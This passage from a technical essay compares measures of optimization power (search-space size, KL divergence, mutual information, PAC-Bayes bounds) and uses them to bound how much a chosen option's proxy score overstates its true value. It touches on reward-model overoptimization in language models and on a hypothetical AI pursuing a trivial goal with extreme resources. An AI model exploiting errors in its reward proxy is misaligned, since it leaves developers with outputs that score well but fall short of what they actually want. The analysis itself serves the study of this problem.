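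The remaining premise, that the optimizer finds the worst error, usually fails in the hiring example. Among a thousand applicants, the most overrated one has an expected error of 32 points, but the top scorer's expected error is only 23, because real ability also helps people reach the top. The two expected errors are close only when errors vary much more than true values do. The premise also assumes a thorough search. An employer who receives a thousand applications, reads ten at random and hires the top scorer among them should expect an error of 11 points.

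Learning theory doesn't need this last premise, because its bounds hold for every option at once and therefore for every way of choosing. Suppose one learner tests all million rules and takes the best, and another picks a rule without looking at the data. The bound of 0.03 applies to both, although the second learner's sample accuracy equals its true accuracy on average. Low capacity therefore guarantees a small gap between the two accuracies, but the gap can also be small when capacity is high. Using capacity to measure optimization power assumes that the search gets close to the worst case.

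That assumption can be far off. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a bound of this kind may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly, as many large neural networks do. Other bounds replace the size of the class with the amount of information the chosen model contains about the data, so they do depend on how the learner searches.

### Sampling error and wrongly specified proxies

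Capacity bounds also cover only part of the proxy error. An option's error has two components:

$$\text{score} - \text{true value} = (\text{score} - \text{expected score}) + (\text{expected score} - \text{true value}).$$

Sampling error comes from using a limited number of examples. A second error would remain even with unlimited examples, because the proxy measures the wrong thing.

In the hiring example, the applicants correspond to the rules in a hypothesis class, and the test questions correspond to the training examples. Suppose the test's error, with its standard deviation of 10, has two independent sources: luck in which questions came up, with a standard deviation of 8, and a tendency to reward self-confidence, with a standard deviation of 6. (The squares add, so 64 + 36 = 100.) With a thousand applicants, the top scorer is overrated by 23 points on average. If the employer sets four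 times as many questions, the standard deviation due to luck falls to 4 and the average overrating falls to 14 points. An endless test would eliminate luck, but the top scorer would still be overrated by 10 points on average.

Maier and colleagues make the same point about training AI. Even if developers can bound how far a model falls short on the stated objective, it could still fall arbitrarily far short of what they actually want. Maier and colleagues nevertheless suggest limiting optimization, either directly by stopping training early or indirectly by restricting the model's representational capacity.

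Restricting capacity might help with a wrongly specified proxy, but the bounds don't show that it will. If the proxy's errors were like independent draws from a bell curve, a smaller set of options would have a smaller worst error on average, but they may not be. A restriction may also exclude good options, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the choice of class as a trade-off, because a smaller class overfits less but its best member may be worse. A restriction may also fail to exclude the options that exploit the proxy. If an employer shortlists two people and one of them has bought the test questions, the employer will almost certainly hire that person, even though the search space is only 1 bit.

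## Searching a huge space weakly and a small space intensely

Suppose an engineer chooses a bridge design by making 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible designs. The proxy is a computer simulation that gives each design a score. In Search A, the engineer draws eight designs at random from the whole space and keeps the highest scorer. In Search B, the engineer fixes 980 of the decisions in advance, scores all 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) ways of making the other 20, and keeps the highest scorer.

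| Measure, in bits | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-space size (log₂ *N*) | 1,000 | 20 |
| KL divergence | 1.74 | 20 |
| Expected outcome score | 3.92 | 20 |

Search A is much larger than search B by the first measure but much weaker by the other two. Its KL divergence is calculated from the best-of-*n* formula with *n* = 8. Search B always returns the same design, which a random draw from its space would have a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance of producing. The engineer would have to draw about 2.9 million designs from the larger space, instead of eight, to reach a KL divergence of 20 bits. The size of that space would still be 1,000 bits.

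The table measures each search against its own space, but Search B's result also has a KL divergence of 20 bits from the full space of 2<sup>1000</sup> designs if the engineer settled the 980 fixed decisions by tossing coins. Each of the 2<sup>980</sup> possible sequences of tosses leads to a different winner, so the result is equally likely to be any of 2<sup>980</sup> designs, and the KL divergence is 1,000 − 980 = 20 bits. If we instead take the 980 decisions as given, the result is a single design and the KL divergence is 1,000 bits. As with the recruiter's screening, the 20-bit figure would be too low if the engineer had copied those decisions from a bridge that had done well in the same simulation.

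### The ceiling on bits

Search B gets as many bits as its space allows. When the baseline gives all *N* options the same probability,

$$\text{KL divergence} = \log_2 N - H,$$

where *H* is the entropy of the result, meaning the uncertainty, in bits, about which option the search will return. Entropy is never negative, so the KL divergence can't exceed log₂ *N*, and it reaches that ceiling only if the search always returns the same option. The outcome score has the same ceiling, because at least one option, the result itself, is as good as the result.

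In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth (2021) applies this limit to recruitment. An employer who tested everyone on Earth would get only about 33 bits of selection, because there are only about ten billion people. Requiring a one-in-a-million expert in developmental biology uses about 20 of those bits, which leaves about 13 for other requirements, such as clear writing or mathematical ability.

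Even enormous effort doesn't raise the maximum number of bits a goal allows. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. The AI can achieve at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

If the baseline is not uniform, the least likely option sets the ceiling instead. Suppose a language model answers a question with "yes" one time in a billion and "no" otherwise. A search that always returns "yes" has a KL divergence of about 30 bits, even though the space has only two options, a size of 1 bit.

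In a continuous space, there is no upper limit on the bits of optimization. Suppose an employer is choosing a cut-off score between 0 and 100, and the baseline is equally likely to put it anywhere in that range. The baseline has a one in 10,000 chance of landing in the best interval 0.01 points wide, so a cut-off in that interval represents 13.3 bits. Each further decimal place of precision adds 3.3 bits. The VC dimension of cut-offs is still 1, so a class with almost no capacity can support any number of bits.

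### Hopeless options

The ceiling suggests an objection to bits. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* wrote that the score seemed "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else". Enlarging the space often doesn't make a problem harder. Someone compressing the human genome might look for the shortest program that outputs it among all programs under 1 gigabyte, or among all those under 10 gigabytes. The choice probably doesn't affect the work or the answer. But if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

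Armstrong later gave a simpler case, which he credited to the same reader. An agent wants to print the smallest number it can, so it prints 0. The agent scores 33 bits if its printer is limited to ten digits and 66 bits if the limit is twenty, although it makes the same obvious choice in both cases.

Both examples count all options equally, and the objection is much weaker when the baseline reflects what would have happened without optimization. Suppose an employer tests eight applicants and hires the top scorer, which is 3 bits of optimization. A million people who never took the test then apply, and the employer gives each of them a score of zero. Counting all 1,000,008 applications equally raises the total to 19.9 bits, although the employer hires the same person with the same proxy error. If the baseline gives the newcomers no weight, the total stays at 3 bits. It barely changes even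 if the baseline gives them a combined probability of 1%, because the top scorer's baseline probability only falls from 12.5% to 12.4%.

The objection is a bigger problem for search-space size. The logarithm of the number of applications also rises to 19.9, and a plain count has no weights that could be adjusted to correct this, so someone has to decide which options belong in the space.

In best-of-*n* sampling from a language model, the baseline automatically gives little weight to useless options. Almost all possible strings of characters are gibberish, but the model rarely produces them, so they add almost nothing to the number of bits.

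### Searches that do not sample

Another reader of the same essay thought that the shape of the space should count as well as its size. He considered finding the highest peak in a mountain range a greater achievement than climbing a single hill, even if both summits were equally rare among random points. Yudkowsky replied that this was also a question about effort, which his measure leaves out. He considered a program that plays provably correct checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient, and thought it didn't matter that the program followed a fixed procedure.

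The same number of bits can therefore take very different amounts of work. Suppose the million designs in Search B were arranged in a line, and testing any design revealed whether the best one lay to its left or right. The engineer could use binary search, which means testing the middle design, discarding half the line, and repeating. This would take about 20 tests instead of a million, but the result would still be worth 20 bits and the size of the space would still be 20 bits.

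Gradient descent can gain bits even faster. Suppose a score depends on 100 adjustable numbers and falls with the square of the distance from the best setting. The baseline picks a point at random from a 100-dimensional ball centred on that setting. The share of the ball's volume within a fraction *r* of its radius is *r*<sup>100</sup>, so halving the distance to the centre makes a result at least as good 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely by chance. With a suitable step size, gradient descent halves the distance at every step, so each step adds 100 bits. Ten steps add 1,000 bits, and random sampling would need roughly 2<sup>1000</sup> draws to do as well.

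Wentworth draws a similar contrast between selecting people and training them. An employer who wants *k* independent skills, each of which half the population has, must test about 2<sup>*k*</sup> people to find someone with all of them. Teaching someone the same skills takes only as long as teaching each one in turn, and can produce a person with a combination of skills that nobody in the pool had. In the 2019 discussion that Garrabrant started, one participant guessed that gradient descent is capable of between thousands and trillions of bits of optimization, since it can train image classifiers with millions of parameters.

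The width of that guess reflects how hard it is to count bits for a real network. David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the four types of Goodhart effect, tried to apply Yudkowsky's measure to gradient descent. He noticed that an optimizer may examine one small region in very fine detail and miss a far better region that a coarser optimizer may find. The coarser one seemed to him clearly more powerful, but he didn't know how to express this, because the number of states depends on how finely one divides the space.

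The two versions of bits can rank the two optimizers differently. Suppose the first optimizer always ends up in the same billionth of the space, at the top of a low peak, while 3% of the space, on a higher peak, scores at least as well. The second ends up in the best 1%. KL divergence gives the first about 30 bits and the second 6.6. The outcome score gives the first only 5.1 bits and the second at least 6.6, which agrees with Manheim's judgment. The outcome score solves the problem in principle, but calculating it requires knowing how much of the space scores at least as well, including parts neither optimizer visited.

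One of Manheim's readers suggested measuring training by how much it narrows the distribution of a network's weights. Manheim answered that this kind of entropy isn't comparable with Yudkowsky's count of better states. He added that gradient descent can fail badly on some problems and converge very fast on others because of a lucky starting point, so any measurement of an optimizer depends on the problem as well as the optimizer.

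### Equal scores reached by different routes

One participant in the 2019 discussion thought local search might seem worse than random sampling only because it reaches much higher proxy scores, which would make it the stronger optimizer. Garrabrant's proposed experiment rules out this explanation by comparing points with the same proxy score.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran the experiment with small neural networks, each with three hidden layers of ten units. One network was the target. They first trained it on 1,023 points of random data, because untrained networks were so smooth that the proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained to match the target's values at only 50 points.

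They then drew a million random points, recorded the proxy score and true value of each, and moved the same points through 50 gradient steps to improve their proxy scores. They sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy score and compared the true values within each band. Averaged over ten repetitions, the gradient-optimized points had fairly consistently worse true values than the random points in the same band.

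The result reversed when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the target's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. The gradient-optimized points then did significantly better than the random ones. As a check, the experimenters drew random points in groups of 100 and kept the best of each group. Within a band, these points had the same true values as ordinary random points, as expected.

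Bits can't explain these differences, because points in the same band have equal outcome scores. Search-space size can't explain the reversal either, because the networks and their inputs stayed the same and only the way of fitting the proxy changed.

Another participant's explanation is based on slopes. If the proxy score is the target plus an error, its slope is the target's slope plus the error's slope, and gradient descent mostly follows whichever is steeper. An error that rises and falls by one point over every 10 units of distance has a slope of at most 0.63, while one that does so over every 0.1 units has slopes of up to 63. Random sampling encounters the same range of errors in both cases, but gradient descent is much more likely to follow the error in the second. Matching the proxy's slopes to the target's makes the error flatter near the sampled points, which fits the reversal.

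The experiment shows that the route can matter, but it is weak evidence about which route is worse in practice. The networks were tiny, and one critic thought random functions were a poor model of realistic proxies, which usually fail because they leave out something that matters. Manheim, who had tried similar simulations, agreed that random functions were a bad starting point.

Local search may also avoid some failures. Water flowing downhill from a random place in the United States is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. If working rockets have many neighbours that nearly work, and designs that merely trick the judge have few neighbours that nearly trick it, local search would tend to find the working rockets.

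### Active information

A separate body of work on search compares every method with uniform random sampling. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, marks some options as acceptable and writes *p* for the probability that a random draw is acceptable and *q* for the probability that the search's choice is. The improvement, in bits, is the *active information*:

$$\log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

A search with *b* bits of active information does as well as a random draw from a space 2<sup>*b*</sup> times smaller.

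Suppose that only the highest-scoring design is acceptable and only the engineer's final choice counts. Search A is eight times as likely as a single draw to find the best design, which gives 3 bits. In effect, it reduces a space of 2<sup>1000</sup> designs to one of 2<sup>997</sup>. Search B is certain to find the best design in its space, which gives 20 bits and reduces 2<sup>20</sup> designs to one.

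For a search that examines several options, Montañez averages the probability of success over all of them. Both searches then have zero active information, because Search A's eight draws are all random and Search B hits the best design on one of its million tests, the average rate for random draws. A binary search that hits the best design on its twentieth test succeeds on one test in 20, which gives it 15.7 bits. A search scores higher on this version if it is better at choosing where to look, which addresses the complaint that bits leave out the number of trials. But because this version depends on the number of trials, it is a poor guide to proxy error, which doesn't depend on how much effort the search took.

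Montañez proves that a given search can gain *b* or more bits on at most a fraction 2<sup>−*b*</sup> of possible problems, so it can gain 10 bits on at most one in 1,024. This is because no search beats random draws on average across all possible sets of acceptable options of a given size. The bound weights all possible problems equally, regardless of how often they arise in practice. As Montañez notes, a search can still do well on average if the problems it meets are mostly ones that favour it, such as landscapes where nearby options have similar scores.

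That distinction is at the centre of a dispute about where the measure came from. William Dembski and Robert Marks published the measure in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. The journal page for *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) gives his affiliation as the Discovery Institute, which promotes that view. Montañez had worked with both of them. *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper* (Dembski, 2010) lists him as a co-author of a paper on how efficiently a search extracts information from its queries. *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (Intelligent Design the Future, 2026) still presents conservation of information as a pillar of intelligent design.

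Critics object mainly to the conclusion about evolution. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) discusses Weasel, Richard Dawkins's toy program that evolves random letters into a line from *Hamlet*, and puts its active information at about 124 bits. Dembski and Marks argue that natural selection only transfers this information from the shape of the fitness landscape, and that a designer put the information there. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009) replies that the laws of physics could make landscapes smooth enough for natural selection to work.

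Felsenstein and English criticized a later version of the argument in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). A reply stressed that they accepted the theorems, and Felsenstein responded to it in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015). He and English disputed the claim that the theorems imply evolution would do no better than blind search.

The critics are right that the mathematics doesn't imply a designer. Active information is a ratio of two probabilities, and a smooth landscape can make it large, regardless of what made the landscape smooth. The ten steps of gradient descent that gained 1,000 bits also relied on a smooth landscape.

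### Bias and expressivity

Montañez and his students later turned the contrast between narrow and wide search into a formal trade-off. They define a search's *bias* towards a set of options as its probability of choosing from that set minus the probability that a random draw would. Bias can be useful, because a search with no bias towards the good options finds them only as often as a random draw does. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) give the example of a shopper who gets more good bananas by considering only those that are neither underripe nor overripe.

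Lauw, Macias and colleagues (2019), in *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off*, set this against *expressivity*, which measures how widely a search's results vary when its data vary. They average the search's output distribution over all the datasets it might receive and take the entropy of that average:

$$\text{expressivity} = \log_2 N - \text{KL divergence of the averaged output from uniform}.$$

They offer it as an alternative to VC dimension that also covers problems other than classification. If a search always chooses from the same *k* options, its expressivity is at most log₂ *k*. Search B's expressivity is therefore at most 20 bits, because 980 of its decisions are permanently fixed, while Search A's can reach 1,000 bits.

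Lauw and colleagues also prove a general upper bound on expressivity of log₂ *N* minus twice the square of the bias. This bound is often very loose because bias can't exceed 1, so at most 2 bits are subtracted. A search that always returned the same one of the 2<sup>1000</sup> designs would have an expressivity of zero, but the bound would be about 998 bits.

The formula looks like the one for the ceiling on bits, but the averaging changes its meaning. Suppose the engineer uses many different simulations, and every design in a search's space comes out best equally often. The table compares Searches A and B with a third search, which ignores the simulation and always returns the same design from Search B's space of a million. Each KL divergence uses the search's own space as the baseline.

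| Search | KL divergence for one proxy (bits) | Expressivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Search A | 1.74 | 1,000 |
| Search B | 20 | 20 |
| Same design every time | 20 | 0 |

For any single simulation, KL divergence can't distinguish Search B from the search that ignores the scores. Changing the simulation does distinguish them, because only Search B's result changes with it. Only Search B can have favoured a design because errors in the simulation happened to improve its score.

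## Choosing by a noisy score: the bounds that connect bits and capacity

Search A has a much larger space, but Search B selects far more intensely, so the two measures give different answers about which search's winner is likely to be more overrated. The easiest case to work out is one where all the designs are equally good and their scores differ only because of error.

Suppose that each design's error *X* averages zero and has thin tails, in the sense that for every number *t*,

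$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Since e<sup>*tX*</sup> grows exponentially with *X*, this condition can only hold if large errors are very rare. It holds for errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and for any error that stays within a fixed range, with *σ* equal to half the width of the range. It fails for heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives bounds for some of these errors, which grow faster than the bounds below.

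### The largest of *N* errors

Let *M* be the largest of *N* errors. Then e<sup>*tM*</sup> is one of the *N* terms e<sup>*tX*<sub>1</sub></sup>, …, e<sup>*tX*<sub>N</sub></sup>, so it can't exceed their sum, and its expected value is at most *N*e<sup>*t*²*σ*²/2</sup>. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e<sup>*t*𝔼[*M*]</sup> is no larger than the expected value of e<sup>*tM*</sup>. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

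$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive *t*. The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *N*)/*σ*, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For independent errors that follow a bell curve, the bound is 2.1*σ* with ten options (the true value is 1.5*σ*) and 5.3*σ* with a million (the true value is 4.9*σ*). The derivation doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds when the errors are correlated, though it may then be much too high.

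The same inequality bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite class. A rule's agreement with *m* coin tosses is an average of *m* independent values of +1 or −1, which satisfies the thin-tail condition with *σ* = 1/√*m*. The best agreement among *N* rules therefore averages at most √(2 ln *N*/*m*). For the million unrelated rules and 10,000 examples described earlier, the bound is 0.053, and the actual complexity was 0.049.

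### Replacing the number of options with KL divergence

The bound on the largest error assumes that the search finds it. A sharper bound takes account of how far the search moves the choice away from a baseline that ignores the errors, such as a random draw. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof, which rests on an inequality about any two distributions *P* and *Q* and any quantity *f*:

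$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

To prove this, we multiply each probability in *Q* by e<sup>*f*</sup> and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The KL divergence of *P* from this new distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let *P* describe the errors together with the search's choice, let *Q* describe the same errors with the baseline's choice, and let *f* be *t* times the error of the chosen option. The baseline pays no attention to the errors, so the error of its choice behaves like that of any fixed option, and the last term is at most *t*²*σ*²/2. If the search has a KL divergence of *K* nats from the baseline, averaged over the possible errors, then

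$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the choice}] \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best value of *t* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the choice}] \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

One bit of KL divergence therefore allows an expected error of at most 1.18*σ*, and doubling the error takes at least four times as many bits. If the baseline is uniform over *N* options, *K* can't exceed ln *N*. A search that always settles on a single option reaches that limit, which gives the earlier bound for the largest error.

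Only KL divergence will do here. The outcome score averages 1 nat even for a random draw, whose expected error is zero.

The argument works for any thin-tailed quantity, not just errors. Mroueh applies it to the scores a reward model gives to a language model's outputs, and concludes that no algorithm can raise the average score by more than *σ*√(2*K*), where *σ* now describes the scores. *Revisiting scaling laws* applies it to true reward, alongside a second limit set by the amount of preference data.

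The baseline must not depend on the errors. For example, if a recruiter has already screened the pool with the same test, the bound doesn't include the error that the screening introduced.

For Searches A and B, with independent errors that follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the size of the space, *σ*√(2 ln *N*) | 37*σ* | 5.3*σ* |
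| Bound from KL divergence, *σ*√(2*K*) | 1.55*σ* | 5.3*σ* |
| Actual expected error | 1.42*σ* | 4.9*σ* |

Search A's 1.74 bits are 1.20 nats, so the bound based on bits is √(2 × 1.20) = 1.55. Its actual error is the expected largest of eight draws from a bell curve. The other 2<sup>1000</sup> or so designs don't affect it because the engineer never looked at them. The bound based on the size of the space is 26 times Search A's actual error, and it puts the two searches in the wrong order. For Search B, which examines every option and takes the best, the two bounds are equal.

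### How much the choice depends on the errors

KL divergence can also overstate the error. The search that always returned the same design from Search B's space had a KL divergence of 20 bits, just like Search B. But it never used the scores, so its expected error is zero.

*Mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reveals about another, separates the two. Here it is the KL divergence between the distribution of the choice given the errors and the overall distribution of the choice, averaged over the possible errors. If the search ignores the errors, the two distributions are the same and the mutual information is zero.

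For any fixed baseline, the log ratio inside the KL divergence splits into two parts, one comparing the choice given the errors with the overall distribution of choices, and one comparing that overall distribution with the baseline. Taking averages gives an identity that Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use in designing learning algorithms:

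$$\text{expected KL from baseline} = \text{mutual information} + \text{KL of the overall distribution from baseline}.$$

The last term can't be negative, so mutual information never exceeds the expected KL divergence from a fixed baseline. If the engineer in Search B always fixes the same 980 decisions in advance, those decisions account for 980 of the winner's 1,000 bits, measured against the full space. Only the remaining 20 bits can come from selecting for lucky errors.

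Mutual information also equals the entropy of the choice minus the entropy that remains once the errors are known. The entropy of a choice among *N* options is at most ln *N* nats, so the mutual information is too. The entropy of the choice is essentially the expressivity that Lauw and colleagues defined, and the remaining entropy is the search's own randomness. Search A has an expressivity of 1,000 bits, but 998.26 of those come from the random draw of eight designs, leaving 1.74 bits of mutual information.

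The proof of the KL bound works for any baseline that ignores the errors, so the baseline can be the search's own overall distribution of choices. That gives the sharpest version, with *I* for the mutual information in nats:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the choice}] \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}.$$

Russo and Zou (2015) proved this bound in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, which studies how analysts mislead themselves by exploring data and then reporting what they found. In their example, Alice measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss over a period she fixed in advance, so her reported correlation will tend to be too high. Bob has the same data but looks at some averages first, picks a period that seems interesting, discards the half of the genes with low activity, and reports the strongest correlation among the rest. Bob could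 have reported any of 6,000 correlations, but that number reveals little about his bias, which depends on how much the errors in those correlations influenced each step of his exploration.

Some selection steps may not depend on the errors in the reported scores. Suppose an analyst picks the biological marker that varies most between samples and then reports its average. If the measurements follow bell curves with equal spread, a sample's average is independent of its variance, so the reported average is unbiased even if the analyst chose among a million markers. Similarly, an employer's preference for applicants with large feet does not bias the chosen applicants' test scores, provided that foot size is unrelated to luck on the test.

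Russo and Zou also consider picking at random from the top *m*<sub>0</sub> of *m* options with independent errors. The mutual information is ln(*m*/*m*<sub>0</sub>), the same as the bits for a fixed bar. In a large pool, picking from the top quarter gives an expected error of 1.27*σ*, and the bound is 1.67*σ*. For the top 1%, the expected error is 2.67*σ* and the bound is 3.03*σ*.

For independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, Russo and Zou prove that when an analyst picks the highest score, the average squared error lies between *H*/8 − 2.5 and 10*H* + 1.5, where *H* is the entropy of the choice in nats. The lower bound shows that the average squared error in this setting must be large when *H* is very large. An upper bound alone would leave open the possibility that a search uses a lot of information with little error. The constants are loose, and the lower bound is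 below zero until *H* passes 20 nats.

If someone draws outputs from a language model and scores them with a fixed reward model, each output's error is also fixed, and only the draw is random. The KL bound still holds if *σ* describes the spread of errors across baseline outputs and the error is measured relative to the baseline average. Mutual information is harder to apply because it requires a range of reward models that might have been used instead. A search that always returned the same output would have zero expected error over such a range, but the actual reward model might badly overrate that output.

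### From noisy scores to overfitting

In machine learning, the errors come from the random sample of training examples. Xu and Raginsky show that if *I* is the mutual information between the training data and the chosen function, the expected generalization gap for accuracy on *m* examples is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2m}}.$$

This follows from the previous bound because a single right-or-wrong answer has *σ* = 1/2, and averaging *m* of them divides *σ* by √*m*. The learner with 1,024 rules for ten coin tosses has a mutual information of 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. Its bound is therefore 59 percentage points, and its actual gap is 50. A learner that picks one of the 1,024 rules without using the data has a bound of zero.

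Low capacity limits *I* in this formula, and therefore how much the choice can depend on the errors. Russo and Zou consider a class with VC dimension *d* and *m* fixed examples with random labels, where *m* is at least *d*. They prove that the labels the chosen rule gives to these examples can carry at most *d* ln(e*m*/*d*) nats of information about the true labels.

The *Gibbs algorithm* is a learner that can stay far below that cap. It picks a function at random, with probability proportional to a fixed baseline weight times e<sup>−*β* × error rate on the sample</sup>. When *β* is 0, it ignores the data, and as *β* grows, it concentrates on the functions that fit best. Xu and Raginsky cite a bound of *β*/(2*m*) on its expected gap. With *β* = 100 and *m* = 10,000 examples, the bound is half a percentage point, whatever the VC dimension of the class.

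A weak search of a huge class has a small gap, so it is safe from overfitting, but it may still choose a function that performs poorly. Xu and Raginsky's guarantee that the Gibbs algorithm does nearly as well as the best function also includes the term ln(1/*q*)/*β*, where *q* is the baseline weight of the best function. For a million equally weighted functions and *β* = 100, this term is 0.14. For 2<sup>1000</sup> functions it is 6.9, which makes the guarantee useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1.

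Russo and Zou simulated the same kind of random selection, choosing 100 results from a pool of 1,000 real effects and 100,000 spurious ones. When the real effects were strong, random selection was about as accurate as taking the top 100 and much less biased. At intermediate strengths, it was still less biased but picked fewer real effects.

A learner that satisfies a bound on expected error can still have a huge gap on rare occasions, as long as its average gap is small. Keeping the probability of a large gap below *δ* under Xu and Raginsky's guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with *I*/*δ*, so at *δ* = 0.01 each nat is multiplied by 100. In the finite-class bound, the number of examples grows only logarithmically as *δ* shrinks.

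### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this weakness by returning to a fixed baseline, which they call a *prior*. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, presents them as an extension of the union bound to infinite classes, in which KL divergence from the prior takes the place of ln *N*. They apply to learners that output a distribution over functions and draw one at random. In a version due mainly to Olivier Catoni, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every such distribution at once has an average gap of at most

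$$\frac{\lambda}{8m} + \frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

where *K* is its KL divergence from the prior in nats, and *λ* is a positive number fixed before anyone sees the data. If *K* is known in advance, the best *λ* reduces this to √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*m*)).

For a single function, *K* is the logarithm of one over its prior probability. With a uniform prior over *N* functions, *K* is ln *N*, and Alquier recovers the finite-class bound. With an uneven prior, *K* is smaller for functions with higher prior probability. For example, a function with a prior probability of 1/4 has a *K* of 2 bits, even if the class contains 2<sup>1000</sup> others.

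In continuous classes, the KL divergence depends on the precision of the choice. For the employer who learns a cut-off score between 0 and 100, with a uniform prior, an exact cut-off has an infinite KL divergence. If the employer instead draws the cut-off at random from an interval 0.01 points wide, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, and with 10,000 examples the gap is at most 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

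Mutual information is usually smaller than KL divergence from a prior, but it depends on what the learner would have chosen from other samples, which can't be observed in a single training run. The KL divergence requires only the prior and the learner's actual output. The two approaches coincide when the prior is the learner's average output over all possible samples. According to Alquier, other researchers overlooked Catoni's technique for adapting the prior to the problem and later rediscovered it as mutual information bounds.

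### When options share their errors

Suppose that Search B's million designs fall into 1,024 families of 1,024, and that designs in the same family differ only in their rivets, so their errors are almost identical. The best design will have an expected error of about 3.2*σ*, because there are effectively only 1,024 different errors. But if tiny differences between rivets still determine a unique winner, the search gets 20 bits and the bound stays at 5.3*σ*, even though the last 10 bits, which select a design within a family, add almost no error.

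Learned cut-offs behave the same way. With 10,000 coin-toss labels, the information is at most 9.2 nats, which limits the gap to 2.1 percentage points, but the actual gap for the best cut-off is only 0.8 points.

*Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) gives an extreme example. An arrow on a flat surface has its tail at the centre of a circle and its tip at random coordinates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The options are the directions around the circle, and an option's error is how far the arrow reaches in that direction. The most overrated option is the direction in which the arrow points, and its error is the arrow's length, which averages 1.25. That is smaller than the expected error for the best of eight independent options. But every bound so far is infinite, because there are infinitely many directions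 and specifying one exactly takes infinitely many bits.

*Chaining* is an older technique for dealing with shared errors. It starts from one fixed direction, whose error averages zero, and approaches the chosen direction in steps, first to a representative of the half-circle that contains it, then of the quarter, then of the eighth, and so on. The error of the choice is the sum of the changes along the way. Each step covers about half the distance of the one before, so the spread of each change is about half as large. Classical chaining bounds each change by the number of pieces at that scale. Asadi and colleagues instead use the mutual information *I<sub>k</sub>* between the errors and the piece, of radius at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, that contains the choice:

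$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the choice}] \le 3\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{k} 2^{-k}\sqrt{I_k}.$$

Fine distinctions add information but receive little weight. At *k* = 10, for instance, there are 4,096 arcs and up to 8.3 nats of information, but the weight is below 0.001.

To test the bound, Asadi and colleagues considered a search that picks the best direction with some small probability and otherwise picks one at random:

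| Probability of picking the best direction | Expected error | Classical chaining | Chaining with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 19.04 | 19.04 |
| 1/20 | 0.063 | 19.04 | 1.10 |
| 1/400 | 0.003 | 19.04 | 0.06 |

Unlike the classical bound, the new bound falls as the search weakens. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) points out that the two bounds are the same when the search always finds the maximum. Both are too high by a factor of 15 or more in every row. Chaining is better at explaining which bits matter than at predicting the size of the error.

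It also means that the thousands or trillions of bits people attribute to gradient descent needn't imply an enormous proxy error. In the earlier example with 100 adjustable numbers, gradient descent gained 100 bits at every step by halving its distance from the best setting. Suppose that the proxy error can change by only a limited amount per unit of distance. The tenth step is 1/512 as long as the first, so the limit on how much error it can add is also 1/512 as large, even though each step gains 100 bits.

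### When options also differ in true value

So far every option has been equally good, which makes selection pointless. Now suppose that true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and that each score adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation *σ*. A high score could come from high value, a lucky error, or both. With *σ* = *τ* = 1, an error of at least 6 points has a probability of about one in a billion. A value at least 3 points above average and an error of at least 3 points each have a probability of about one in 740, so the probability of both is about one in 550,000. A 6-point lead is therefore far more likely to come from a mixture of value and error than from error alone.

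For bell curves the expected split is exact. If the winner's score is *s* above average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value gained}] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s.$$

Both shares stay the same however high the score, so each additional point of score brings the same amount of true value. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this to dispute the common belief that optimizing an imperfect proxy hard enough must fail. It describes the proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

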